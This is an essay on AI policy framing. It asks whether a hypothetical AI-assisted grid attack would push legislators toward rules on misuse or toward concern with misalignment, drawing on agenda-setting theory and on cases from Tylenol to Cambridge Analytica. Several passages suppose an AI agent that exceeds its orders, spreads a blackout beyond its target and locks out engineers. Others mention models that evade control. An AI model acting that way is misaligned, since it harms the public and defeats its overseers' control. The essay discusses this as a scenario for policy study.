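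Critics can go further and say that the developer knew the risk. Stone described how reformers use the idea of a calculated risk to make injuries look deliberate when a company could predict roughly how many people its product would injure and sold it anyway. AI developers have made this argument easier, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After a disaster, a company would try to present it as an accident, for example by saying that no test could have caught the fault.

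Advocates could also present the AI itself as the culprit, with aims of its own. That would make misalignment vivid, but it might shift blame away from the developer, and people may not find it convincing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same action and gave the developer a strong causal role.

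After the grid attack, the model's developer would stress the extremists' intent, while the utility would call the attack unforeseeable, making its own part look more like an accident. Victims' lawyers would look for carelessness at both companies, since the extremists couldn't pay compensation. If the lawyers succeeded, more people would share the blame, but policy would not necessarily broaden, because a company that failed to stop a dangerous customer would be told to monitor its customers better, which still addresses misuse. Misalignment would enter the debate only if someone showed that the model did things its users hadn't asked for, or that the careless developer was also building systems it couldn't control.

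Stone thought a causal story does best when it matches widely held values, when prominent people tell it, and when its remedy doesn't take much wealth or power away from anyone. The story about extremists easily meets these conditions. No legitimate business loses money when police hunt terrorists, whereas limits on training powerful models would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal. She also thought complicated explanations do badly in politics because they don't identify anyone who could have prevented the harm. An accurate account of the grid attack might include the extremists, the utilities' shared passwords, a capable model and competition between AI developers, but a five-minute television interview would probably cover only the extremists.

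### The contest over blame

In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) treat the aftermath of a crisis as a contest between frames. A crisis threatens politicians' careers as well as their policies, so office-holders and their critics each promote an account that suits them. They argue about how serious the event was and whether its cause lay inside or outside the system the government was running. An outside cause, such as an unexpected enemy, protects the people in charge, while an inside cause, such as a regulator that ignored warnings, threatens them and gives their opponents a reason to demand reform.

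Opponents try to punish office-holders for the crisis, while defenders of existing policy face people who want to change it. If the defenders refuse any change and the critics want to replace everything, either they deadlock or the stronger side forces through a reform. If both sides take more moderate positions, they usually settle on small adjustments. The fight over blame and the fight over policy can end differently, so a government may change its policy without losing a minister, or the reverse.

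Boin and colleagues compared 15 crises to find out what decides these struggles. Leaders tended to escape blame more easily if people saw the cause as external, and if they had public goodwill and friendly news coverage. A commission of experts was also generally safer for leaders than a parliamentary inquiry, where opponents could ask the questions.

If extremists used AI to cause a blackout, nearly everyone in power would have a reason to blame the extremists, including the government, the utility and the AI company. To blame misalignment, ministers would have to admit that they had let companies build systems nobody could reliably control. Few would do that during the crisis, so a government that had been in office for years would probably narrow the framing to misuse. A government elected a month earlier would have more freedom to broaden it, because attacking its predecessor's whole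 approach to AI would do the predecessor more damage than a narrower criticism.

The inquiry's instructions could matter as much as its membership. Investigators who have to find out who ordered the attack can finish without checking whether the agent did anything on its own, whereas those who have to reconstruct the agent's actions hour by hour are likely to find any signs of misalignment.

The contest can also end with no change. Many crises don't lead to reform, as Boin and 't Hart point out in *From Crisis to Reform?* (2022), and whether one does depends partly on which frame comes to dominate. After the grid attack, a government might pay for repairs and pass nothing else, which would neither broaden nor narrow the policy framing of AI risk.

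### The committee that takes charge

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that the frame also depends on where officials make the decisions. They used "venues" for the committees, agencies and courts with authority over a subject, and "policy image" for how people generally see it. Venues and policy images affect each other. An agriculture committee tends to see pesticides as a way to grow more food, while an environmental agency tends to see them as poisons. Whichever is in charge will hire staff, call witnesses and collect figures that fit its view.

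Nuclear power in the United States is one of the main examples in agenda-setting research. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, and both bodies regarded nuclear power as progress. Opponents who failed to persuade them went to courts, state regulators and other committees, where they could raise safety and cost. Political scientists call this venue shopping. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, news coverage had turned against the industry and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, so the accident confirmed a negative image that nuclear power already had.

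After an attack on the American grid, the congressional homeland security and energy committees would have the strongest claim to take charge. They would want to know how the attackers got in and why the power stayed off for nine days. A science committee would be more likely to ask what the model could do and how its developer had tested it. The government's testing centre might not add much on misalignment, since its mandate already directs it towards cybersecurity and weapons. The choice of venue would also outlast the emergency, as an agency that gets the job in the first month may still be writing the official threat assessments five years later.

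Security agencies wouldn't necessarily ignore misalignment, however. Shah and colleagues' idea of treating a model as an untrusted insider would be familiar to intelligence agencies. Intelligence officers might take a deceptive model more seriously than would a department whose main task is to help companies sell AI.

### Whether a new field is easier to reframe

AI has fewer settled institutions than nuclear power had in the 1950s. In an established policy field, dominant groups act as gatekeepers and control how people frame the issues, as Lemke, Trein and Varone explain in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* (2023). In a new field, more groups compete to define the issues, and they take their case to whichever venue suits them.

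Lemke and colleagues illustrated the idea with German AI policy. They sorted 1,035 statements that politicians, interest groups, experts and officials made in newspapers, parliament and a government consultation during the year before and the year after Germany adopted its AI strategy in 2018. Speakers stressed somewhat different problems and remedies in the three settings, which is typical of a new field. The debates showed some signs of converging over the two years.

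An attack before such convergence could push AI policy in almost any direction. After convergence, a new frame would have to displace an established one. Lemke and colleagues attribute convergence partly to pressure to set priorities, which makes it harder for each group to promote only its own issues. A disaster would suddenly increase that pressure, so one attack could both determine the frame and make it harder to change afterward.

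The openness may also help outsiders more than alignment researchers. In the German case, it was unclear whether AI would get its own policy community or whether existing communities would take it over. Electricity security already has regulators, trade associations and technical standards. If those institutions took over AI policy after a grid attack, its gatekeepers would come from electricity security.

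American evidence suggests that officials are more likely to add a new concern to an old frame than to replace the frame. Ethics came up often in the strategy documents that Schiff analysed, but most of the events and statistics in them concerned economic gains or competition with other countries. Officials also justified ethical measures by those economic and competitive aims, arguing, for instance, that consumers would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

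After an attack, alignment could enter security policy in a similar way, as a way to ensure that military and utility systems obey orders. Researchers would then get money and attention, which counts as broadening. But officials would have little reason to adopt the parts of the alignment agenda that hinder security, such as limits on how quickly the government's own systems become more powerful.

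Public alarm might have little effect on which frame policymakers choose. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterward too. Congress also followed when the public talked about AI and the economy, but not when it talked about ethics. Members of Congress still raised ethics more often than the public did, in 28% of their messages compared with 5%.

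If the same pattern held after the grid attack, frightened voters would get legislators to talk about AI but would not determine which of its dangers legislators discussed. However, Twitter data from three ordinary years is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to thousands of deaths, and the method is better at showing that one group's attention preceded another's than that it caused it.

Britain reframed AI quickly in response to a sense of crisis, without a disaster. Prominent generative AI models released in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about threats to humanity, and Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the UK government changed its approach to governing AI in response. This is good evidence that a catastrophe would broaden the framing, since the new frame covered far more than any harm that had occurred. The frame was also easy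 to change again, and by February 2025 ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute to stress security. When the framing changes this easily, a misuse disaster could shift it quickly, but advocates of any frame would have to keep defending it afterwards.

### One attack with the facts changed

Specific facts make the predictions more definite. In the simplest version of the grid attack, a domestic extremist group uses a model that it can reach only through the developer's service, the agent does what the group asks, and no broad AI bill is waiting in the legislature. The theories mostly predict a narrower framing in this case, because there are obvious human culprits to blame, officials already have drafts on hacking and utility security, and the committees that take charge specialise in those subjects.

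Now suppose investigators announce within a week that the attackers were military hackers from a hostile foreign state. The cause is now entirely external, which helps office-holders escape blame. Defence, intelligence and foreign affairs committees claim jurisdiction, and their members already have proposals for sanctions and tighter export controls. The frame should narrow further, and may also shift towards what Schiff calls the competition frame, in which the greatest danger is that another country gets ahead in AI. A legislator who proposed slowing AI development to study misalignment would have to explain why this wouldn't help the attackers.

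If the extremists are domestic but used an open-weight model, the developer becomes a much more prominent target for blame. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The developer can't close the attackers' account or hand over their conversations, because it never had either. Critics can tell Stone's inadvertent story, in which the company meant no harm but published something dangerous and couldn't take it back. Legislators then turn to rules on who may publish which models.

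That would still narrow the framing, since the rules would concern access to AI. But it could later broaden the framing in one way that the foreign attack could not. Rules on publication require someone to test models first, and an agency that tests whether a model can attack a grid could later also test whether it tries to evade control. This probably wouldn't happen if the open model came from a hostile country, because domestic tests wouldn't reach the developer and legislators would return to sanctions and export controls.

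Alignment advocates would be helped most by the fact that the agent exceeded its orders and spread the blackout far beyond the one city the extremists had chosen. The attack would involve both misuse and misalignment, so advocates would no longer have to generalise from the first to the second. They would finally have what Birkland calls a focusing event, as seismologists do after an earthquake. The developer would also find it harder to say that the model was just a tool, since most of the deaths resulted from actions nobody had told it to take.

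Agenda-setting theory predicts a shift towards a broader frame, but the older story would remain influential. Many American states have a felony murder rule, under which people can be guilty of murder if someone dies during a serious crime they commit, even if they intended no death. Prosecutors and voters used to that idea would readily hold the extremists responsible for everything the agent did. For the frame to broaden, investigators would also have to establish the agent's role early. If a report on its unrequested actions appeared 18 months later, the legislature might already have passed its law.

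The final case combines the simplest attack with a broad bill that is already pending. Its sponsors have spent two years on it, a committee has held hearings, and it would require developers to test for weapons assistance, hacking and attempts to evade control. Under Kingdon's theory, the bill matters a great deal even though the attack is the same. The sponsors only have to present the blackout as the reason to vote now, and colleagues who want to act quickly have a finished text to vote on.

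The bill's clauses on evading control would be the most vulnerable. Opponents could correctly point out that the agent had obeyed its users, and offer to support the rest of the bill if the sponsors dropped those clauses. Boin and colleagues' account of such contests suggests that defenders of existing policy often try to contain a reform they can't stop. A broad bill could therefore broaden the framing of AI risk, but only if its sponsors cared enough about loss of control to refuse a quick and popular compromise.

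Kingdon's and Stone's theories differ most clearly if the agent exceeds its orders and no broad bill is ready. Stone's theory suggests that the facts would give advocates a persuasive new story and that the frame could broaden. Kingdon's theory suggests that legislators would discuss misalignment for several weeks and then pass their existing bill on hackers.

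## Past attacks that produced narrow rules

Agenda-setting theory mostly predicts that legislators will respond to an attack by passing existing proposals for dealing with attackers. Four American cases, involving poisoned medicine, anthrax, terrorism and computer hacking, fit that prediction. Each also has a related danger that needs no attacker: liver damage from the medicine, accidental releases of germs from laboratories, flooding from hurricanes, and faulty software. These dangers are the closest historical counterparts to misaligned AI, so how the government handled them matters as much as the new laws. The cases can't show how often attacks lead to narrow laws, because they are well-known examples of attacks that did.

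### The Tylenol poisonings

Over a few days from 29 September 1982, seven people in and around Chicago died after taking capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol that someone had filled with cyanide and put back on shop shelves. By 5 October the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had recalled every Tylenol product in the country, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). No one has been convicted of the murders.

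The remedy, sealed packaging, already existed. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, traces it back to the early 1900s. Companies mostly used it to stop customers from stealing, sampling the contents or switching caps to get a lower price. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that 10% to 30% of the affected packages already met its new standard, and that sealing the others would cost a cent or two each.

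Companies also had a reason to want a federal rule, because they faced the prospect of different rules in every town. Cook County, which includes Chicago, required sealed containers within weeks, and the drug industry asked for federal action. The FDA met industry experts and based its rule on their recommendations, according to its *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). It issued the rule on 5 November 1982, five weeks after the first deaths.

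By comparison, the government spent most of the 1960s trying to persuade parents to lock up dangerous household products before Congress passed a law on child-resistant packaging in 1970. That law led to tests that packages had to pass. Hamm points out that the 1982 rule had no such test. The rule required a barrier or indicator that could reasonably be expected to show visible signs of tampering, and whether a package met that standard was a matter of judgement.

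The poisonings also led to a new federal crime. When President Ronald Reagan signed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in October 1983, he described the danger as the harm that "a single deranged person" can do. He said that federal jurisdiction over the Chicago case had been doubtful and that tampering was a misdemeanour under existing law (Reagan Library, 1983). The Act set a maximum penalty of life in prison for tampering that caused a death.

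Reagan had blocked an earlier version of the tampering provision that January, although he supported its aim. Congress had attached it to a wider crime bill, and his memorandum at the Reagan Library (1983) shows that he objected to other parts of that bill, including a new office to direct drug policy. The provision passed easily once it stood alone. An alignment clause attached to a popular security bill could fail in the same way if a president or committee rejected the whole bill over something else.

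The crime of tampering covered food, drugs, cosmetics and other consumer products, but the packaging rule was much narrower. It exempted skin products, toothpaste, insulin and throat lozenges. The FDA also declined to extend it to dietary supplements in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), even though many supplements come in the kind of capsule that poisoners had used. The agency never required tamper-resistant packaging for food, but food companies adopted it anyway, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

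More poisonings led to changes in the rules, all aimed at poisoners. Three people died in 1986, and from 1990 hard capsules needed either two protective features or one plus a sealed capsule. Two more people died in 1991 after taking cyanide in fake Sudafed capsules, even though the blister pack had been cut and the capsules were the wrong size. The FDA considered banning hard capsules but decided against it, and in 1998 it required manufacturers to seal them. It also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", because the packaging worked only if customers noticed the damage.

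Acetaminophen itself was killing more people than the Chicago poisoner had. FDA's *Organ-Specific Warnings* (2009) gives the agency's estimate that unintentional overdoses killed about 100 people a year, which would equal the poisoner's toll roughly every four weeks. An FDA panel had recommended a warning about severe liver damage in 1977, five years before the poisonings. The agency declined to mention the liver in its 1988 proposal, required a warning for heavy drinkers in 1998 and issued a general liver warning only in 2009.

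ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* reports that the Johnson & Johnson unit that makes Tylenol opposed the liver warning in 1977, calling it unnecessary and frightening. FDA officials blamed the later delays on changing research, small budgets and a cumbersome process for older drugs. Concern about tampering therefore didn't extend to the drug's own risks, even at the FDA, which was responsible for both. The packaging rule cost little and helped the company win back customers, while the liver warning threatened the company's claim that Tylenol was safer than aspirin.

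### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone sent letters containing anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*.

Congress already had a law to build on. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Laboratories didn't have to register such transfers at the time, so in 1996 Congress ordered health officials to list the most dangerous agents and register laboratories that sent or received them. This left a large gap, because laboratories that kept these agents without transferring them didn't have to register.

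After the letters, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. The resulting rules cover a list of germs and toxins called select agents. The health department lists agents that threaten people, and the agriculture department lists those that threaten animals or plants. A laboratory that wants to work with them must register, appoint a responsible official and meet requirements for safety, security, training and records. The FBI then checks the people who will have access for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal record or suspected terrorist links. Inspectors visit the laboratory, which must report any theft, loss or release.

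By 2021 this system covered 233 registered organisations and 8,367 people with active FBI checks, according to a history by the Federal Select Agent Program (2023). Officials denied access to 22 people that year.

Most of these controls were not designed to stop someone like the likely culprit, whose job already gave him lawful access to the bacteria. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

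The suspicion about Ivins led Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama to order reviews of laboratory security. It also led officials to create a category called Tier 1 in 2012, with stricter security for the agents most open to deliberate misuse. These changes addressed the insider threat, which the original rules had handled badly. But an insider is still an attacker, so the new evidence about who had sent the letters improved the rules without changing the view that the danger was a deliberate attack.

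Laboratory accidents received less attention, although the attacks made them more likely in one respect. As biodefence money paid for more research, the number of laboratories at the highest safety level rose from five before the attacks to 15 by 2007, including at least one still in planning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that none of the 12 agencies it asked was responsible for tracking the whole expansion.

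GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that one body assess the combined risk from these laboratories and develop national standards for building and running them. White House security staff disagreed with the recommendation in 2012, and GAO closed it as not implemented. Agencies did adopt a narrower recommendation to define exposure to dangerous agents clearly and to share lessons from accidents.

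Then, in May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years, as Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018) recounts. The mistakes went back almost to the start of the new rules. Laboratories often kill a germ before shipping it so that others can study it safely, but that step had failed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many such failures had happened since 2003. A year later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) concluded that the select agent programme still didn't meet all the requirements of effective oversight, and some agencies were overseeing their own laboratories.

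The rules also cover accidents, requiring safety plans as well as locks and background checks. By 2023, laboratories had filed almost 3,600 reports of releases. Only three of the exposures made a worker ill, and nobody outside a laboratory caught anything. This is a good record, but the anthrax shipments show that laboratories can fail to notice a release and therefore not report it.

The duties cover only germs on a list drawn up mainly with attackers in mind, so a dangerous experiment on an unlisted germ falls outside them, however likely an accident may be. In August 2026, about 25 years after the letters, the National Institutes of Health drafted a biosafety policy that would close part of that gap by covering all biohazards.

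### Emergency management after September 11

The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Early in 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had already recommended a homeland security agency built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In March, a congressman introduced a bill based on the recommendation, but it made little progress before the attacks. President Bush at first preferred a small White House office, then proposed a full department in June 2002.

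Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November, and FEMA joined it in March 2003 along with 21 other agencies. FEMA had previously been independent, and in the 1990s its director had sat in the president's cabinet. The new department's first three statutory duties were to prevent terrorist attacks, to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism, and to limit the damage and help with recovery when attacks occurred.

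The legislators who wrote the law foresaw the danger of narrowing. They gave the department a broad mandate on paper, which included responsibility for natural disasters, and in another clause they told it not to neglect duties unrelated to homeland security.

Money and staff, however, shifted toward terrorism. Grants that helped states prepare for emergencies moved to other parts of the Department of Homeland Security, where most funding was for terrorism. Of the 15 disasters officials chose for national planning, 12 were attacks, and the others were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. In July 2005, GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local emergency services to have were useful for both attacks and other disasters. Terrorism funding could therefore also help in a flood, but only by paying for skills and equipment needed in both situations.

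Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooding most of New Orleans and killing more than 1,300 people. Official reviews differed on how far the reorganisation was to blame. The department's inspector general concluded in 2006 that preparation for terrorism had overshadowed preparation for natural hazards. A Senate committee found that FEMA had lost some of its influence with state and local officials when the preparedness grants moved elsewhere. But the committee also found weaknesses that predated the department, and serious failures by the state government of Louisiana and the city government of New Orleans.

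Other evidence complicates the case against the reorganisation. FEMA responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. In 2004, after it had joined the new department, it handled four hurricanes in Florida without a comparable collapse. It also paid for an exercise that year in which a fictional hurricane flooded New Orleans, although the follow-up planning was unfinished when Katrina hit. Some of the failures had nothing to do with FEMA, since the Army Corps of Engineers had designed the city's faulty floodwalls.

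Congress repaired part of the damage in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. The law returned most preparedness work and grants to FEMA and made it harder for the secretary of homeland security to take them away again. It also required FEMA's administrator to have experience in emergency management, which Michael Brown, the director during Katrina, had largely lacked before joining the agency. FEMA remained inside the department, but its statutory mission now explicitly included natural disasters alongside terrorism.

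### Hackers and faulty software

American computer crime law grew out of a series of intrusions. In 1983, a group of young men from Milwaukee, known as the 414s after their area code, broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They often got in by trying common or default passwords. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had already introduced a computer crime bill in Congress in 1977, and several states had passed their own laws.

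The popular film *WarGames*, released that summer, also influenced the debate. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer then tries to launch real nuclear missiles, and its operators can't safely switch it off. The story contains both a careless hacker and a machine outside human control. The House committee report on the 1984 computer crime bill cited the film as a realistic picture of how hackers could dial into computers, and the law that followed dealt with hackers.

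Congress passed the first federal computer crime law as part of the large crime package that Reagan had been urging when he signed the tampering act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expanded the law in 1986. The central offence is accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. For a prosecutor, it doesn't matter much whether the manufacturer made access easy by setting a default password.

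In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from computer to computer. He hadn't meant it to do damage, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. He was convicted under the act, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not that he intended the harm.

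This is probably the closest precedent for the version of the grid attack in which the extremists' agent goes beyond its orders. The program's unexpected behaviour caused most of the damage, but the law required only one human decision at the start for a conviction. A court could convict the extremists in the same way without examining why the agent locked out the engineers.

The Morris worm did have one broader result. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to security emergencies. The centre later helped companies learn about flaws in their products. Its work improved security without making anyone liable for the flaws.

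Software companies' liability stayed weak, partly because customers usually accept licences that disclaim most responsibility and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. The federal computer crime law allows some victims to sue, but the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, barred them from using that provision to sue over negligently designed hardware or software. Victims could still bring claims under other laws.

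The law also made some faults harder to find. Security researchers worried that probing a product for flaws could count as unauthorised access, and some companies threatened to sue them. The Supreme Court narrowed part of the offence in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith. People who study AI systems by trying to make them misbehave could face a similar problem if legislators responded to the grid attack with broad offences for misusing AI.

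In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress passed no such law. Federal agencies began requiring their suppliers to attest that they developed software securely. The White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

Faulty software can cause a disaster without a hacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a defective update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed it to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Trespass normally covers intruders, so Delta was relying partly on a legal category meant for hackers to sue its own supplier.

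The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which requires manufacturers to build security into digital products and fix flaws for years after sale. Most of these duties start in December 2027. A separate directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Individuals can claim compensation if a defect injures them or damages their property, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a hacker exploited the defect. These broader rules come about 40 years after the American hacking law and mostly apply outside the United States.

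### Whether the narrow rules displaced wider ones

The best evidence of displacement comes from emergency management, probably because Congress moved an existing agency instead of writing an additional rule. FEMA's staff, grants and access to the president were limited, so devoting more of them to terrorism left less for hurricanes. The packaging rule, in contrast, made companies buy seals. Writing it took some of the FDA's time, but the record contains no evidence that a liver warning was close to approval and was displaced.

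The form of the response therefore matters for AI. A law requiring companies to check their customers' identities would resemble the packaging rule, since companies would do most of the work. Moving the government's AI testing centre into a counterterrorism agency would be more like what happened to FEMA. The move could weaken tests for loss of control even if the new mandate told officials to keep running them, as the 2002 law told officials to keep working on natural disasters.

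The anthrax rules modestly broadened policy by imposing safety duties that many laboratories hadn't had before. But fear of attacks also led to funding for more laboratories, which created more places where an accident could happen, so the total risk may not have fallen even though each laboratory was better supervised. A government could make the same mistake after the grid attack by funding powerful defensive AI systems faster than anyone could test them.

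In computer law, the 2001 amendment closed off one possible route to holding manufacturers responsible. The effect was fairly small, because the licences and court decisions that protected manufacturers would have remained without it.

The pattern looks weaker in most of the cases after estimating what would have happened without the attacks. By 1982 the FDA had left the liver warning undecided for five years, and the manufacturer would have opposed it anyway. Sealed packaging would probably have spread slowly, since a minority of products used it before the poisonings. The FDA expected many companies to adopt it voluntarily, but it made that prediction after the deaths had frightened their customers.

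Controls on dangerous germs would probably also have tightened eventually, since Congress had acted in 1996 after an incident in which nobody died. There is less reason to think a national system for preventing laboratory accidents would have appeared, because no strong proposal for one was close to passing in 2001. Congress had been considering computer crime bills for years before the 414s, and software companies avoided liability even in countries with different hacking laws.

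September 11 made a bigger difference. Without it, the Hart-Rudman plan would probably not have been carried out, and FEMA would have faced Katrina as an independent agency. It might still have performed badly. In February 2001, the Bush administration had already proposed ending Project Impact, FEMA's main programme to help towns reduce damage from natural disasters. But the agency would have kept its preparedness grants and its closer ties with the states, and the Senate committee considered both important.

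An established programme has more to lose from a narrow response than a neglected programme does. FEMA had a good reputation and broad duties before 2001, whereas the liver warning was a stalled recommendation. Alignment was between the two in 2026, because California law and the EU code already covered loss of control.

The timing of past corrections gives little reason to rely on policy correcting itself. Congress restored much of FEMA's work 13 months after Hurricane Katrina, because the neglected danger had caused a disaster. Liver damage from acetaminophen killed patients one at a time, and the warning took 32 years. If loss of control of AI resembles a hurricane, governments might correct a narrow policy soon after the first disaster, but that won't help if the disaster is too large to recover from. If it resembles acetaminophen poisoning, with many small failures that look unrelated,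 governments might not correct the policy for decades.

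## Past events where the law went beyond the cause, or the cause was disputed

Some disasters have led to laws much broader than the harm that prompted them. After the sedative thalidomide injured thousands of babies, Congress made companies prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. After a political consultancy misused data from Facebook, California regulated how large companies in almost every industry handle personal information.

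In two other cases, officials changed their account of the cause. In one, they first suspected that a bomb had destroyed a passenger jet, then blamed a fuel tank. In the other, they wrote new safety rules after a deadly explosion in Texas, then called the fire behind it a crime. The deaths and damage stayed the same, so these cases give some idea of how much the stated cause matters.

### Thalidomide and proof that drugs work

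In the late 1950s, doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The drug didn't go on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. But by 1962, about 20,000 American patients had taken it in an unregulated trial.

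Congress already had a drug bill, but its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, was mainly concerned about high prices and heavy advertising for drugs that did little. Kefauver chaired the Senate's antitrust and monopoly subcommittee, as EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* notes, and had begun hearings on the industry in 1959. His bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962, opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee had stripped out much of it.

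In July the Washington Post reported Kelsey's resistance to thalidomide. Kefauver "saw an opening", according to RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation*, and President John F. Kennedy pressed for a stronger bill. Congress passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. The new law required the company to wait for approval and gave the FDA 180 days to decide. The agency also had to check whether drugs it had approved as safe since 1938 worked. The law gave it control of prescription drug advertising, required regular factory inspections, and made companies report adverse reactions.

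Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Supporters connected the requirement to thalidomide by arguing that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, an argument the FDA still gives in its history of the law. A patient who takes a useless drug accepts its risks for no benefit and may go without a better treatment. Nobody could make a similar argument for the patent-licensing provision, which would have cost the companies a great deal and was not in the final law.

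Britain, a rough comparison, had hundreds of thalidomide victims but no equivalent of Kefauver's bill. The committee its government set up in 1963 reviewed new drugs for safety, and Parliament didn't add effectiveness until 1968, six years after Congress did. The countries differed in other ways, but that delay is about what one would expect if Kefauver's bill was the reason American law covered effectiveness sooner.

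After the grid attack, alignment advocates could similarly argue that no model is secure unless it reliably does what its operators intend.

### Cambridge Analytica and California's privacy law

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, and it also collected data about their friends, as Facebook's rules then allowed. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. When newspapers reported the details in March 2018, Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

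Facebook first described the affair as misuse by outsiders. It said that Kogan had broken its rules by passing the data on and that Cambridge Analytica had falsely promised to delete it. It also rejected the term "data breach", because users had agreed to share their information and nobody had broken into its systems. This was largely accurate but didn't help the company much, because it meant that Facebook's ordinary rules had let a quiz collect information about millions of people who never took it. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, conceded that Facebook had broken its users' trust too, and in April he told Congress that the company had taken too narrow a view of its responsibilities.

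By then a general privacy law was already headed for California's ballot. CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* traces it to a dinner party where a Google engineer told Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, that Americans would be horrified to learn how much Google knew about them. Mactaggart spent two years researching the wording, according to CIO Dive. In September 2017 he and Mary Ross proposed a ballot initiative, which lets California voters pass a law without the legislature. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, it would have let people stop certain businesses from selling or disclosing their personal information.

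Technology companies contributed $1 million to fight the initiative, and Mactaggart spent $3.2 million promoting it. Facebook contributed to the opposition in February 2018 but reversed its position by April. Robert Hertzberg, a state senator who helped write the eventual law, thought tens of millions of dollars from the industry could have discouraged the effort. After the scandal, few companies wanted to campaign publicly against privacy.

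By May the initiative seemed to have enough support to reach the November ballot. That worried legislators and companies, because a law passed by voters is much harder to amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a privacy law first, which it did on 28 June, a few hours before the deadline, according to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Another California Data Privacy Law*, says legislators acted hastily to stop something more restrictive. The initiative, for example, would have barred companies from charging people more or giving them worse service for refusing to let their data be sold.

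The law's preamble names Cambridge Analytica and says the company misused people's data. Hertzberg told IVN's *California Wave* that the bill addressed issues related to the scandal and also included a right to have data deleted and protection for children. But most of the companies the law covers, such as large retailers, had no connection with Facebook or elections.

The scandal probably didn't create the law, since the initiative might have reached the ballot without it. It mainly weakened the opposition. The European Union's privacy regulation, which took effect in May 2018, also had an influence. Hertzberg noted that the big technology companies had already paid for the legal work to comply with it, so they were better prepared for a Californian law.

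A ready proposal was not enough either. California's legislators had let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies, and the initiative succeeded because it threatened to bypass them. Congress faced no such threat. Its members questioned Zuckerberg for two days and introduced several privacy bills, but passed no general privacy law in the next six years.

This is the closest precedent for broadening after misuse. The company blamed outsiders who broke its rules, but the legislature regulated ordinary business anyway. It is an imperfect precedent for AI because California's law covered personal data, which Cambridge Analytica had misused, while a law on loss of control would address a danger that the grid attackers hadn't exploited, at least if their agent did as it was told. The case shows that blame can spread from an attacker to a company, but it is weaker evidence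 that concern would spread from misuse to misalignment.

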